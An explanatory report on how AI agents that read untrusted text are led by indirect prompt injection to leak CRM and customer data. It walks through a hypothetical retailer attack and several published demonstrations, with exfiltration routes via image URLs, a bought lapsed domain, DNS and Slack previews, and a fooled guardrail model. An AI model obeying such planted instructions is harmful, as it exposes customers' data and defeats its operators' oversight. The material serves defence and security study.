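# Data exfiltration through AI agents that read untrusted text and can reach sensitive databases

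## How can an agent that summarises complaints leak a customer database?

Exfiltration is the unauthorised transfer of data to someone outside an organisation. The thief usually has to get in first, for instance with a stolen password or through a flaw in a server. Language models, which are programs that take in text and continue it, have created another way to steal data because they follow instructions in ordinary English. Many companies now let one read incoming messages and consult internal records to handle routine correspondence. An outsider can send a message that contains instructions, and the model may follow them. If it does, the company's own software fetches the data and sends it out, and the outsider never enters the company's systems.

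Commercial products have had this weakness. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reported on flaws that exposed customer data through agents from the software company Salesforce. A simpler example, set at an invented company, shows the mechanism.

### The complaints agent and its tools

An online retailer receives 500 complaints a day through a form on its website. Anyone can fill in the form, which asks for an email address and has a large box for the complaint. The retailer also keeps 200,000 customer records, each with a name, a postal address, a phone number and a list of orders. An agent reads the complaints, checks what each customer ordered, writes a daily digest for the staff and sends the replies.

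In this report, an agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that the surrounding software makes available to it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, wrote in an issue brief that the term has no settled definition, though its own working description also centres on the use of external tools. The model can only produce text, so to look up a customer it writes a short structured request that names the tool and the customer. Ordinary software recognises the request, runs the search with the retailer's credentials and returns the result to the model, which then continues the task.

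The retailer has been fairly careful about what each tool can do:

| Tool | Everyday use | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Read complaints | Opens each new complaint in the queue | Complaints only |
| Look up records | Finds the complainant's orders | Any of the 200,000 records, at most 50 per search, no changes |
| Send reply | Answers the complainant | Only to the email address on the complaint |
| Write digest | Summarises the day's complaints | Staff only |

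The lookup tool covers every record because the agent has to search for customers who forget their order numbers or misspell their names when they complain.

A model's context is all the input it has at one moment. For the complaints agent, this includes the retailer's instructions, the complaint and the results of any lookups. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) explains that the software joins all of this into one sequence, and that the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from. The retailer wrote the instructions and owns the records, but the complaint is untrusted input, meaning any text or image that someone outside the organisation can write and the agent will read.

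### One hostile complaint, from the web form to the attacker's inbox

1. Submission. The attacker fills in the form with a working email address and complains about a late parcel. Part of the text addresses the agent instead of the staff, and asks for other customers' details as though this were a normal part of handling the case. The attacker has nothing more to do.

2. Reading. The agent reaches the complaint in its queue and opens it, as it opens the other 499. The attacker's instructions are now in the context, alongside the retailer's.

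3. Record lookup. If the model follows them, it requests a search for customers in some large town. The software runs the search and returns 50 records.

4. Packaging. The model copies the names, addresses and phone numbers into a draft reply. This step needs no tool at all, since rearranging text is what the model does all day.

5. Delivery. The agent sends the reply to the address on the complaint, which belongs to the attacker. The reply tool has served as an exit channel, the general term for any route by which data the agent holds can reach an outsider. In the digest, staff see a complaint about a late parcel, answered.

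According to the log, the agent made four tool calls. It opened one complaint, ran one search, sent one reply and added one line to the digest. Each call is within the limits in the table. The limit of 50 records per search slows the theft, because the attacker would need 4,000 searches to copy the whole database, but the retailer's rules don't forbid any individual search.

Step 3 depends on the model obeying the attacker's instructions. Models do not behave the same way every time, and Willison said only that there was "a very good chance" of obedience. Newer models resist better. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. But an attacker can easily try again after a refusal, and ten differently worded complaints in a day would make up only 2% of the retailer's queue.

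*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Park of Trend Micro, which sells security products, opens with a similar case. An agent that handles support tickets has posted every authentication token (a string that proves to a system who is logged in) from a company's production database to a public comment thread. The agent used its own account and its approved tools, and no alarm went off. Park names no victim and uses the scene to introduce attacks that Trend Micro's researchers built themselves. But monitoring for unusual accounts or forbidden operations would find nothing in the retailer's logs either.

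The attacker needs a way to submit text that the agent will read, but does not need an account with the retailer, malware or a stolen password. The retailer has given the same agent access to the records and a means of sending messages out. OpenAI says such an attack requires a "source", through which the attacker influences the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Willison's "lethal trifecta" counts private data separately, alongside untrusted content and outward communication.

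### The confused deputy

The retailer's rules failed because they check which program is requesting records, but not on whose behalf. The agent is permitted to search the records, so the rules allowed the search.

Security researchers call a program in this position a confused deputy. The program has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority tricks the program into using it for them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because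 the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing information.

Hardy's explanation was that the compiler ran with "authority stemming from two sources", the customer and Tymshare, and could not keep them apart. Hardy did not blame the code that wrote the output, which had been correct when it was written. The remedy Hardy proposed was for the program to hold a separate permission for each file and present the relevant one with each request. A customer with no right to the billing file would then have had no permission to pass to the compiler.

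The complaints agent is in much the same position. It has the retailer's authority but, while handling one complaint, follows the attacker's directions. It is less clear whether a remedy like Hardy's can work on it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but that language models are "inherently confusable", so developers can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful. David C proposes measuring the possible harm by the worst that could happen if the attacker had the agent's tools directly. By this measure, the retailer has come close to putting a search box over 200,000 customer records on its public website.

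### How the attack got its name

In September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was told to translate a text. The text contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed that instruction instead. A day later, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) proposed the name "prompt injection", after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Willison saw that the trick was a security problem because developers were building products by adding strangers' text to the end of their own instructions. In a second post within the week, *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) admitted to having no reliable defence.

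In those examples, the troublesome text came from the person using the model. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than an agent's user or operator hides instructions in material that the agent reads. They showed that text on a web page, invisible to the human visitor, could steer the Bing Chat assistant when it read the page. They also observed that a model given only a goal could work out some of the actions itself, so an attacker might not have to script each step. The paper, from February 2023, lists as a future possibility an attack on a personal assistant that reads emails, has access to personal data and can send emails, which is essentially the same kind of system as the retailer's agent.

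Terminology has been loose ever since. NIST, the US standards institute, uses "agent hijacking" as another name for indirect prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as an attack by a third party, which excludes users who attack a model themselves. But Willison complained in 2025 that many people had come to associate the term with those users.

### SQL injection, direct attacks and accidents

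Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a website pastes whatever a visitor types as a name into a query, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead and make the database run it. Parameterised queries reliably prevent this by passing the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The retailer could use parameterised queries everywhere and still lose the 50 records, because the hostile complaint contains no SQL and the agent's search is a valid query. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent in language models, with one input for instructions and another for data, but the following April he added that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, given how models worked at the time.

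In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. In the spring of 2026, attackers used Meta's support chatbot to take over Instagram accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) described a video in which an attacker asked the bot to link someone else's account to a new email address, then received a code there that allowed a password reset. Meta blamed a bug that was present in its account recovery system from 17 April to 31 May (*Notice of security incident*, 2026). The company told the authorities in Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Willison (2026) thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked the bot for what they wanted.

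The retailer's agent works for the staff and processes the attacker's complaint without ever holding a conversation with the attacker. If the retailer replaced its web form with a live chat window, the same theft would count as a direct attack. The distinction between direct and indirect attacks is therefore thin in customer service, where outsiders often talk to the agent, but it still matters when working out who can reach an agent. A stranger can reach an internal assistant that only employees can log in to by sending an email that the assistant opens.

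Data can also escape with no attacker involved. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* described an error, first identified on 21 January 2026, in which Microsoft's workplace assistant summarised emails labelled confidential in users' sent and draft folders, despite rules meant to keep it away from them. Turner's *Microsoft Error Sees Confidential Emails Exposed to AI Tool Copilot* reported that Microsoft maintained no unauthorised access had occurred. Repairing a broken control solved Microsoft's problem, but the retailer can't do the same because none of its controls is broken.

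### Untrusted text in a bank transfer

Strangers can get text to an agent through many routes less obvious than a complaint form. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Park, in *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, showed that a model could read text in an image that looks blank to a person, and text formatted as hidden in a Word document.

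Bank transfers have such a field too, the description written by the sender. Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, tested the assistant in the app of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. They sent a target €0.02 and put instructions in the description. Nothing happened until the target asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions. The assistant then fetched the transactions, which brought the description into its context, and the model followed the instructions. The researchers used no malware and had no access to the target's device, although a real attacker would have needed at least a bank account to send the money from.

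The result was phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up credentials or money. Inside the bank's own app, the assistant showed the customer a request to log in again. The request appeared to come from the bank and could refer to the customer's real transactions. Nobody stole any records in this demonstration. A crude attempt triggered Bunq's filters, but a description worded to resemble ordinary payment data got through.

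Vissers and Van hamme write that they and the bank then checked together that the fixes worked. Both work for Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents, and the account of the bank's part comes from them. A second version of Blue41's post calls Bunq only "a leading European bank".

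## What did researchers extract from customer-service and sales agents?

Nobody stole records from Bunq, but researchers extracted customer records in four other demonstrations, which security companies published between July 2025 and September 2026. Each attack started with an email or web form that any stranger could send, and extracted data from a customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database in which a company keeps records of its customers, contacts and sales. Zenity ran two of the demonstrations, and Noma Security and PromptArmor ran one each. All three sell protection to companies that use AI, and they attacked systems they had set up themselves.

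### A copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent

Copilot Studio is a Microsoft product for building agents with little or no programming. One of the examples Microsoft showcased on its official YouTube channel was a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built with it. When a customer emailed, the agent looked up missing details in the company's databases and forwarded the request to the right member of staff. Researchers at Zenity Labs suspected the design was unsafe, so they built a simplified copy and attacked it, as they describe in *AgentFlayer*.

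The copy could read a file of account owners, search a Salesforce CRM and send email. Any message to its inbox triggered it, regardless of who sent it. According to Zenity Labs, McKinsey had configured the original the same way.

The researchers first emailed the agent to find out what it had access to, and it replied with the names of its files and tools. They then asked for one of the files by name, and the agent sent them its full contents. Finally, they told the agent to use its Salesforce search tool, and it replied with dozens of complete customer records, as many as would fit into one email.

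No employee had to open, click or approve anything. Security researchers call this a zero-click attack, one that requires nothing of the victim beyond ordinary use of the system.

Zenity describes exfiltrating the company's "entire CRM", but its test demonstrated less than that. The file had about ten rows, and there were a few dozen customer records. Zenity estimates that the agent could leak at most about 100 rows at a time. At that rate, copying the 200,000 records of the online retailer described earlier would take about 2,000 emails, which a program could send.

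Zenity reported the problem on 21 February 2025. By its account, Microsoft confirmed the behaviour on 13 March, issued a fix on 24 April and paid an $8,000 bounty four days later, rating the flaw critical. Microsoft did not explain the fix, but Zenity concluded from its own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a classifier, a program that tries to recognise injected instructions, and that it now stopped Zenity's emails before they reached the agent.

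*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), from Office 365 for IT Pros, offers an opinion from outside the security trade. The commentator is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports because too many exaggerate, but still found this one "sobering reading" for anyone thinking of introducing such agents.

### ForcedLeak, a sales form and a $5 domain

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature puts an enquiry form on a company's public website. Each submission becomes a "lead", a record of a possible customer, in the company's CRM. An employee can ask an agent built on Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform, to look at a lead and draft an answer. On 28 July 2025, Noma reported to Salesforce that a stranger could use the form to steal other leads' details. Noma named the attack ForcedLeak and published it on 25 September. Nytro (2025), a member of a security forum,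 reposted the full report in *ForcedLeak*.

Noma put its instructions in the form's description field, which accepted 42,000 characters, because most of the other fields allowed only 40 to 80. Submitting the form saved the instructions in the database as part of a lead. They had no effect until an employee, played by the researchers, asked the agent to check the lead and answer the person's questions. That request brought the description into the agent's context. The agent answered the employee but also followed Noma's instructions and gathered the email addresses of the company's leads.

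To get the addresses out, Noma's instructions made the agent include an image in its answer, with the stolen data in the image's URL. To display an image, a browser has to request it from the server that stores it, so the employee's browser sent the data to that server when it showed the answer.

Salesforce defended against this by listing in its pages the domains from which the browser could load images. An attacker's server would normally not be on the list, but the registration of one listed domain had lapsed. Noma bought that domain for $5, and the browser then treated Noma's server as trusted. Noma wrote that without this gap exfiltration "would have been impossible".

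The flaw scored 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, after an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. The score rates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much damage would follow, not whether anyone has exploited it. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the flaw affected any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead switched on. Noma's long list of what an attacker might take includes sales forecasts, internal communications and years of past dealings with customers, but in the test its server received email addresses.

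Salesforce acknowledged the report within three days and recovered the lapsed domain. According to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users, on 8 September the company began to enforce Trusted URLs, a control that lets a customer's agents produce links and images only for domains on an approved list. Willison, who considered ForcedLeak an instance of the lethal trifecta, described the same two fixes, a corrected list of domains for the browser and a new restriction on the agent's output.

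### The guardrail in OpenAI's Agent Builder

In October 2025 OpenAI released Agent Builder, which lets people who do not program join several agents into a workflow. The following week, PromptArmor tested it for *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* by building a three-agent workflow that a sales team might want. One agent read enquiries that strangers had submitted through a Google form. Another fetched the past week's new leads and contacts from Salesforce. The last received the output of both, wrote personal emails to prospective customers and sent them through Gmail. The agents reached these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data sources.

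The researchers then filled in the form as an attacker would, posing as a business partner with a right to see the data. The emailing agent sent the CRM records to the attacker's address.

Zenity had to learn the names of the agent's tools and then get the agent to run a search. PromptArmor did not need to do either, because the workflow fetched customer records on every run. The records were already in the emailing agent's context when it read the hostile enquiry, so it only had to add them to an email it was about to write anyway. The attacker could reach less data, however, because the workflow retrieved only a week of new records, not the whole database.

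Agent Builder has an optional guardrail that can halt a workflow when it detects an attack. PromptArmor placed one directly before the emailing agent and kept the default settings. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, checked the incoming data and was set to stop the workflow if it was at least 70% confident of an attack, but it let the enquiry through. PromptArmor explains that the guardrail is itself a language model, so an attacker can deceive it in the same way as the agents it protects.

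The agent that read the form had come closer to preventing the theft. In its written reasoning, it identified the enquiry as an attempt at manipulation and decided not to act on it. It then passed the text on unchanged, reasoning that forwarding enquiries was its normal job and did not count as obeying them.

PromptArmor did not use the option to have a person approve each email, which could have prevented the theft. The researchers argue that people build such workflows precisely so that they don't have to be involved, and report having seen companies run similar ones with no approval step. That may well be typical, but the result applies only to workflows that don't require approval.

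OpenAI issued no fix, because it had already acknowledged that prompt injection could manipulate workflows built with the product, even when customers used the protections provided. It advised customers to require a person's approval for actions, use recent models and the guardrail, make agents exchange data in fixed formats, and keep untrusted text out of the developer's instructions. PromptArmor objected that this leaves customers to deal with the problem, and that OpenAI had designed the product for people with little technical knowledge, who may not understand the risk.

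### SalesBleed, the same form a year later

In August 2025, before Noma published ForcedLeak, Zenity demonstrated its own web-form attack on Salesforce's Einstein assistant. Its researchers returned to Web-to-Lead in 2026. They reported three flaws in Agentforce to Salesforce on 1 June and published them as SalesBleed on 24 September.

The attack began the same way as ForcedLeak. A stranger submitted a lead containing instructions, and the lead stayed in the CRM until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. 三村 (2026) notes in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性*, a Japanese report on the research, that the agent in Zenity's test environment could search the table of accounts, meaning existing customers, as well as the leads. The researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses. They said they could have requested anything the agent's search tool could reach, which in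 a typical installation "includes accounts, contacts, and more", as quoted by Poireault. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, a Russian account, that the employee's own access rights limited what the agent could reach.

This time, Trusted URLs restricted the agent to an approved list of addresses, and Zenity had no lapsed domain to buy. The researchers found that the control misread certain domain endings and special character sequences, so an address outside the list could get past it. The agent then placed the data in the address of an image, as in ForcedLeak. According to Poireault, the data left through DNS, the system computers use to look up domain names, because the name being looked up can itself contain data. In some cases, Agentforce told the employee that security policy had blocked the content, although Antipov reports that the request containing the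 data had already been sent.

A second route used Slack, the workplace messaging service that Salesforce owns. When someone posts a link, Slack fetches the page behind it to show a preview. When an agent posted a link containing customer data, Slack sent that data to the linked site without anyone clicking the link.

The remaining flaw let the agent reply in Slack conversations without asking the employee first and without showing on whose behalf it was writing. By planting a lead, an outsider could make a company's own agent post phishing messages to its staff, who would have had little reason to doubt them.

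Zenity calls SalesBleed a zero-click attack even though an employee has to ask the agent about the lead. This fits the usual definition because asking such a question is ordinary use of the agent, and ForcedLeak would qualify too. An attacker who uses the form has to wait for an employee to ask, whereas the copy of McKinsey's agent responded within seconds. The wait is only a small disadvantage, because the planted lead stays in the table and, as Antipov points out, every new request about it gives the instructions another chance to work.

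Salesforce fixed the flaw in Trusted URLs on 18 August 2026, according to Poireault, and Zenity confirmed the fix a day later. The Slack flaws took longer. According to 三村, Zenity verified on 20 August that messages now showed who had initiated them, and on 21 September that the agent had to get the user's confirmation before posting. Zenity published its findings three days later.

### What the vendors changed

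| Demonstration | The vendor's change | What the change stops |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of McKinsey's agent | A classifier in front of the agent, as far as Zenity could tell | Emails that resemble known attacks |
| ForcedLeak | Lapsed domain recovered, approved list enforced | Links and images that lead to unapproved domains |
| Agent Builder | None; advice to customers | Depends on what each customer sets up |
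| SalesBleed | Domain check repaired, confirmation required in Slack | Disguised addresses, and posts that no employee has approved |

Microsoft's fix relies on a classifier to detect malicious instructions. It can protect every tool the agent has, but it fails if an attacker rephrases the instructions so that the classifier misses them. Salesforce limited where data could be sent, using a list of approved domains. Ordinary code enforces the list, so the wording of the instructions makes no difference, but the list doesn't stop data from leaving by other routes. The code also has to parse addresses correctly, which it failed to do in SalesBleed.

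The confirmation step in Slack came closest to changing the agent's access, because the agent could no longer post on its own. None of the published accounts describes a vendor preventing an agent from reading strangers' text and searching customer records in the same task. Customers can set some of these limits themselves. Zenity advised Copilot Studio users to specify which addresses may trigger an agent and to think carefully about which tools to connect.

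### Inherent weakness or repairable flaws?

Zenity Labs argues that the weakness is inherent to AI agents. People can phrase the same instruction in countless ways, varying the tone or language or disguising it as a harmless topic, so a filter built to catch one attack will miss others. Zenity compares this to malware, where adding one more sample to a blocklist doesn't solve the problem. After SalesBleed, it extended the argument from the wording of attacks to the design of agents. Any agent that reads records from outsiders, displays links or images, and can search sensitive data has, in the phrase Poireault quotes, "the same three ingredients sitting in the same place".

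Zenity earns money from companies that believe this, but work by other firms supports it. In December 2025, almost eight months after Microsoft's fix, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) described a test agent, built on the same platform, that disclosed credit card data and booked a trip for $0. This shows that other instructions worked after the fix, though not that Zenity's old emails would have. In April 2026, the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, recorded that Capsule Security had found leaks through public forms in both Copilot Studio and Agentforce. Microsoft and Salesforce patched those as well. Salesforce therefore had to fix three separate leaks of this kind in Agentforce in about a year.

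Microsoft and Salesforce have treated each report as a vulnerability to fix. Microsoft classified Zenity's finding as information disclosure, a standard category, and closed the case once the fix was out. After ForcedLeak, Salesforce said it had released patches but conceded that prompt injection was "a complex and evolving area", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*. OpenAI's position is closer to Zenity's, because it tells customers that its protections can fail.

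The repair view has more merit than Zenity allows. Each fix stopped the attack that prompted it, and Zenity confirmed this for both of its own attacks. According to Noma, ForcedLeak could not have worked without the expired domain. The flaw in Trusted URLs was also a conventional software bug, the kind programmers know how to find and fix, and it would have been a bug even without a language model behind it.

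How easily a leak can be blocked depends largely on whether the agent's work requires it to send things to strangers. The Agentforce agents leaked data by displaying images and link previews, which sales staff could do without, and a vendor can hope to close such routes one by one. McKinsey's agent, as Zenity describes it, forwarded requests to colleagues, so a rule that it may write only to staff would have blocked the theft with little disruption. The sales workflow in Agent Builder had to email people who had filled in the form, and the attacker was one of them. A list of approved destinations can't help there, because it would have to include the attacker's address. For such agents, Zenity's view is more convincing, at least while the emailing agent also has access to other customers' records.

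### Test accounts and real customers

None of the researchers reports taking a real customer's data. Zenity worked on its replica of McKinsey's agent and later in a research environment, Noma switched on Web-to-Lead for its study, and PromptArmor wrote its own workflow. Zenity never targeted McKinsey's actual agent, so its result does not show what that agent would have disclosed.

The four results do not apply equally well to real companies. Noma and Zenity found their Agentforce flaws in Salesforce's own product, so customers with similar settings were exposed until the flaws were fixed. In the other two cases, the researchers chose the tools and permissions, following a published example in one and their idea of a typical sales team in the other. Zenity's report on Copilot Studio, Noma's on ForcedLeak and PromptArmor's on Agent Builder describe successful attacks but omit the number of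 failed attempts. They show that theft was possible, but not how reliably an attacker could repeat it.

No theft from a real company by any of these four methods is publicly known. 三村 found no sign in the public material that SalesBleed had been abused, and no entry for it in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. No other account supports the statement in the OECD entry on Capsule's findings that the flaws "were exploited in practice". An AI system generated the entry's summary, which credits the discovery to a security company. The statement is probably an error based on the researchers' demonstration.

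Antipov recalls that in late 2025 attackers compromised the connections between Salesforce and Gainsight, a maker of add-on software. This more familiar kind of attack put many Salesforce customers' data at risk without the need to deceive a model.

The lack of known victims is only moderately reassuring, because the agent's logs would look as ordinary after such a theft as the retailer's did. When Noma published ForcedLeak, it advised companies to check all their existing leads for submissions with unusual instructions or formatting.

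## Why does a model asked to summarise follow instructions in the text?

In all four demonstrations, an agent doing a routine job read a stranger's text that contained instructions for another task. The model followed those instructions because of the form in which it receives text.

### One sequence of tokens

The software around a language model cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them to the model as a single sequence rather than as separate documents. For the complaints agent, the sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions for the job, followed by the request for today's digest. The software then appends the text of each complaint the agent opens and any customer records it looks up. The model calculates which token is likely to come next, the software adds that token to the sequence, and the calculation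 repeats. If the new tokens form a tool request, the software runs the tool.

The retailer's words and the attacker's mix early in this calculation, as Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, explain. The model first turns each token into a list of numbers. It uses the same conversion for all text, so the word "send" gets the same numbers in the system prompt as in a complaint. The model then updates the numbers at each position by adding up information from the sequence so far. In simplified form, one update is:

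*new numbers = sum of (weight × information) over the retailer's tokens + sum of (weight × information) over the stranger's tokens*

The model calculates the weights from the tokens, in ways it learned during training. It may have learned to give a suspicious sentence very little weight, but no rule sets that weight to zero. If the whole complaint had zero weight, the model would have nothing to summarise.

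### Role markers and delimiters

Models get some help in telling sources apart. Developers send a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a reference for programmers who run open models, explains that software converts this list into tokens, often adding control tokens to mark the roles, and that the chat "is still just a sequence of tokens". Formats differ between models. OpenAI's format for gpt-oss, its family of downloadable models, has five roles, and OpenAI warns that the models will not work correctly without that format.

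Well-built software prevents strangers from inserting real markers. But a marker is still just a token in the sequence, and it works because the model learned in training to treat text after a user marker as a request and text after a tool marker as information. An operating system blocks an account without permission from opening a file, while no similar mechanism blocks a model from obeying text that carries a tool marker.

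In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much role markers affect the way a model represents text internally. They wrapped the same passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal numbers which marker surrounded a passage. Because only the markers differed, the classifier could learn only their effect. They then labelled users' messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. In four models, the classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that this text came from the user, and at most 20% that it came from a tool. The models represent text that sounds like a user's request much as they represent text with a genuine user marker.

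The same measure predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages that an agent had to summarise, and varied only the words around it. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent out a secret file 2% of the time when the classifier rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when it rated the command most like user text. The surrounding words could have influenced the agent in other ways, but the pattern also held among attempts where the command was presented as coming from the user. They tested the classifier on only four models, none of them among the largest.

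Markers also compete with other cues, such as the order of the text. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 downloadable models harmless but contradictory instructions, for example on how to write the names of data fields, and changed only where each instruction appeared. When two contradictory instructions were in the same message, the models followed the earlier one between 72% and 95% of the time, depending on the model.

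Developers usually put their own rules in the system message because they assume it has the most authority. When a rule there conflicted with a later line from the user, a tool or a saved note, Alibaba's Qwen models followed the rule only 6% to 42% of the time. The two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank messages by role, followed it 63% and 76% of the time. The two families differ in other ways, but the result suggests that such training makes models more likely to follow the system message. Even so, the better gpt-oss model followed the later line in about a quarter of the conflicts. At most 3% of replies mentioned a contradiction, so a user would rarely have known that the model had dropped an instruction.

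Developers can add delimiters of their own, for instance by enclosing each complaint in tags and telling the model that everything inside them is data. David C cites Microsoft research that found that marking data in such ways makes injection harder. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful engineering practice, but says they "do not create a hard security boundary". An attacker can also type ordinary delimiters.

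### Complaints are supposed to contain requests

The instruction to summarise is more text in the same sequence as the complaint, and the agent can still use its tools while summarising. The model also has to interpret the complaint to summarise it. If a customer writes "please check my account, I was charged twice", the digest has to report that request correctly, and the retailer's agent is supposed to act on it by looking up the order. A rule against acting on anything in a complaint would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from handling complaints.

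In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) object to defences that try to separate instructions from data. Their example is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The request is normal, and its legitimacy depends on whether the approval is real.

Researchers tested this with 8,400 business emails, in pairs that differed by a single clause. One version contained an ordinary request, and the other falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to reply. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B processed the emails with access to an email tool. Its system prompt allowed it to act where the user or a verifiable company policy had authorised it. When the user had asked only for something like a summary, the model should have sent nothing. It replied to 54.0% of the emails with the false claim and 49.8% of the others,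 so the claim only slightly increased the model's existing tendency to reply.

Newer models do better with such emails. Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 replied to fewer than 1% of them. But when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had a second model rewrite the emails in up to 15 rounds, the assistant replied in 96.7% of cases. The second model's most common trick was to quote an invented earlier message from the user in the email, which the assistant accepted as real permission. The best of these emails, unchanged, also worked on OpenAI's gpt-5.4 in 63.3% of cases. These tests measured unauthorised replies, not data theft.

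A legitimate request can also come with an illegitimate one, as in the retailer's case, where the hostile message contained a plausible complaint about a parcel. In another of their tests, which involved no attacker, a colleague's email asked for an internal task that the user had authorised and a message to an outsider that the user had not. OpenAI's gpt-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of the scenarios, gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the user stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for gpt-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

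Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no policy can get every case right. If a genuine email and a forged one look identical to the agent, and it has no way to check them, it must act on each with the same probability *p*. The attack then succeeds with probability *p* and the agent wrongly ignores the genuine request with probability 1 − *p*, so making one error less likely makes the other more likely.

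They acknowledge that such pairs need not exist in every deployment, because some agents can verify claims. The argument is also weaker for database theft than for forged approvals. A retailer can't always tell whether a parcel went missing, but no honest complaint requires the agent to send one customer the addresses of 50 others. An attacker who wants those addresses therefore has reason to disguise the transfer.

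### The Framing Gap

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, tested how much such a disguise helps. They gave an agent a made-up secret and a policy that allowed it to send the secret only to one trusted server, then asked it to summarise a web page. The agent could answer or call a tool for sending data, but the tool was a mock that recorded the call and sent nothing.

Rahman and Kim tested six models from five families, with 10 to 20 trials for each attack. Each trial ran the agent once with a clean page and once with a poisoned page. An attack counted as successful only if the agent leaked the secret in the poisoned run but not in the clean one, which excluded leaks that would have happened anyway.

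The researchers began with ten kinds of overt attack, such as direct orders, text hidden in the page's code and appeals to urgency. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials. They then rewrote one of the attacks so that the page presented the same leak as a routine technical requirement. Some versions presented the secret as a signature that the data needed, or as a configuration value. Others gave the attacker's server a name resembling the trusted one. The signature and configuration versions each succeeded against gpt-4o in 100% of trials, while the undisguised baseline succeeded in none.

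The averages for all six models, over the ten overt attacks and over a set of seven disguised versions plus that baseline, were:

| Model | Overt attacks | Disguised set |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o | 0% | 40.0% |
| gpt-4o-mini | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 10.0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 19.5% | 62.5% |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 22.0% | 86.2% |
| Mistral (7B) | 26.0% | 27.5% |

Disguise made a large difference in every model except Mistral, an exception Rahman and Kim could not explain. Different disguises also worked on different models. The configuration version always worked on gpt-4o but never on gpt-4o-mini.

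The researchers paraphrased the signature attack five times, and its success rate against gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the wording, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of these paraphrases at random would have a 96% chance that at least one worked. But the researchers had started from a version they knew to be effective. When they invented 13 new pretexts on fresh pages, all 130 trials failed. It is therefore much harder to invent a working attack than to vary one, at least by hand.

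The model's confidentiality policy had very little effect on the attacks, so they probably didn't succeed by using clever wording to persuade the model to disobey it. Rahman and Kim tested this with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to see what it contributed. When they deleted the policy and reran the attacks on gpt-4o, the overt attacks still never worked, and the success rate of the disguised ones rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. That difference is no larger than chance could produce, since the same set-up with the policy in place had given 40.0% in the earlier run.

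Rahman and Kim conclude that the model confused data with instructions. It ignored an open demand for the secret because the demand looked out of place on a web page, but it treated the disguised version as part of the task. In further trials, the leaks stopped whenever the page's text labelled the secret a credential, so the page's wording seemed to protect the secret better than the policy did.

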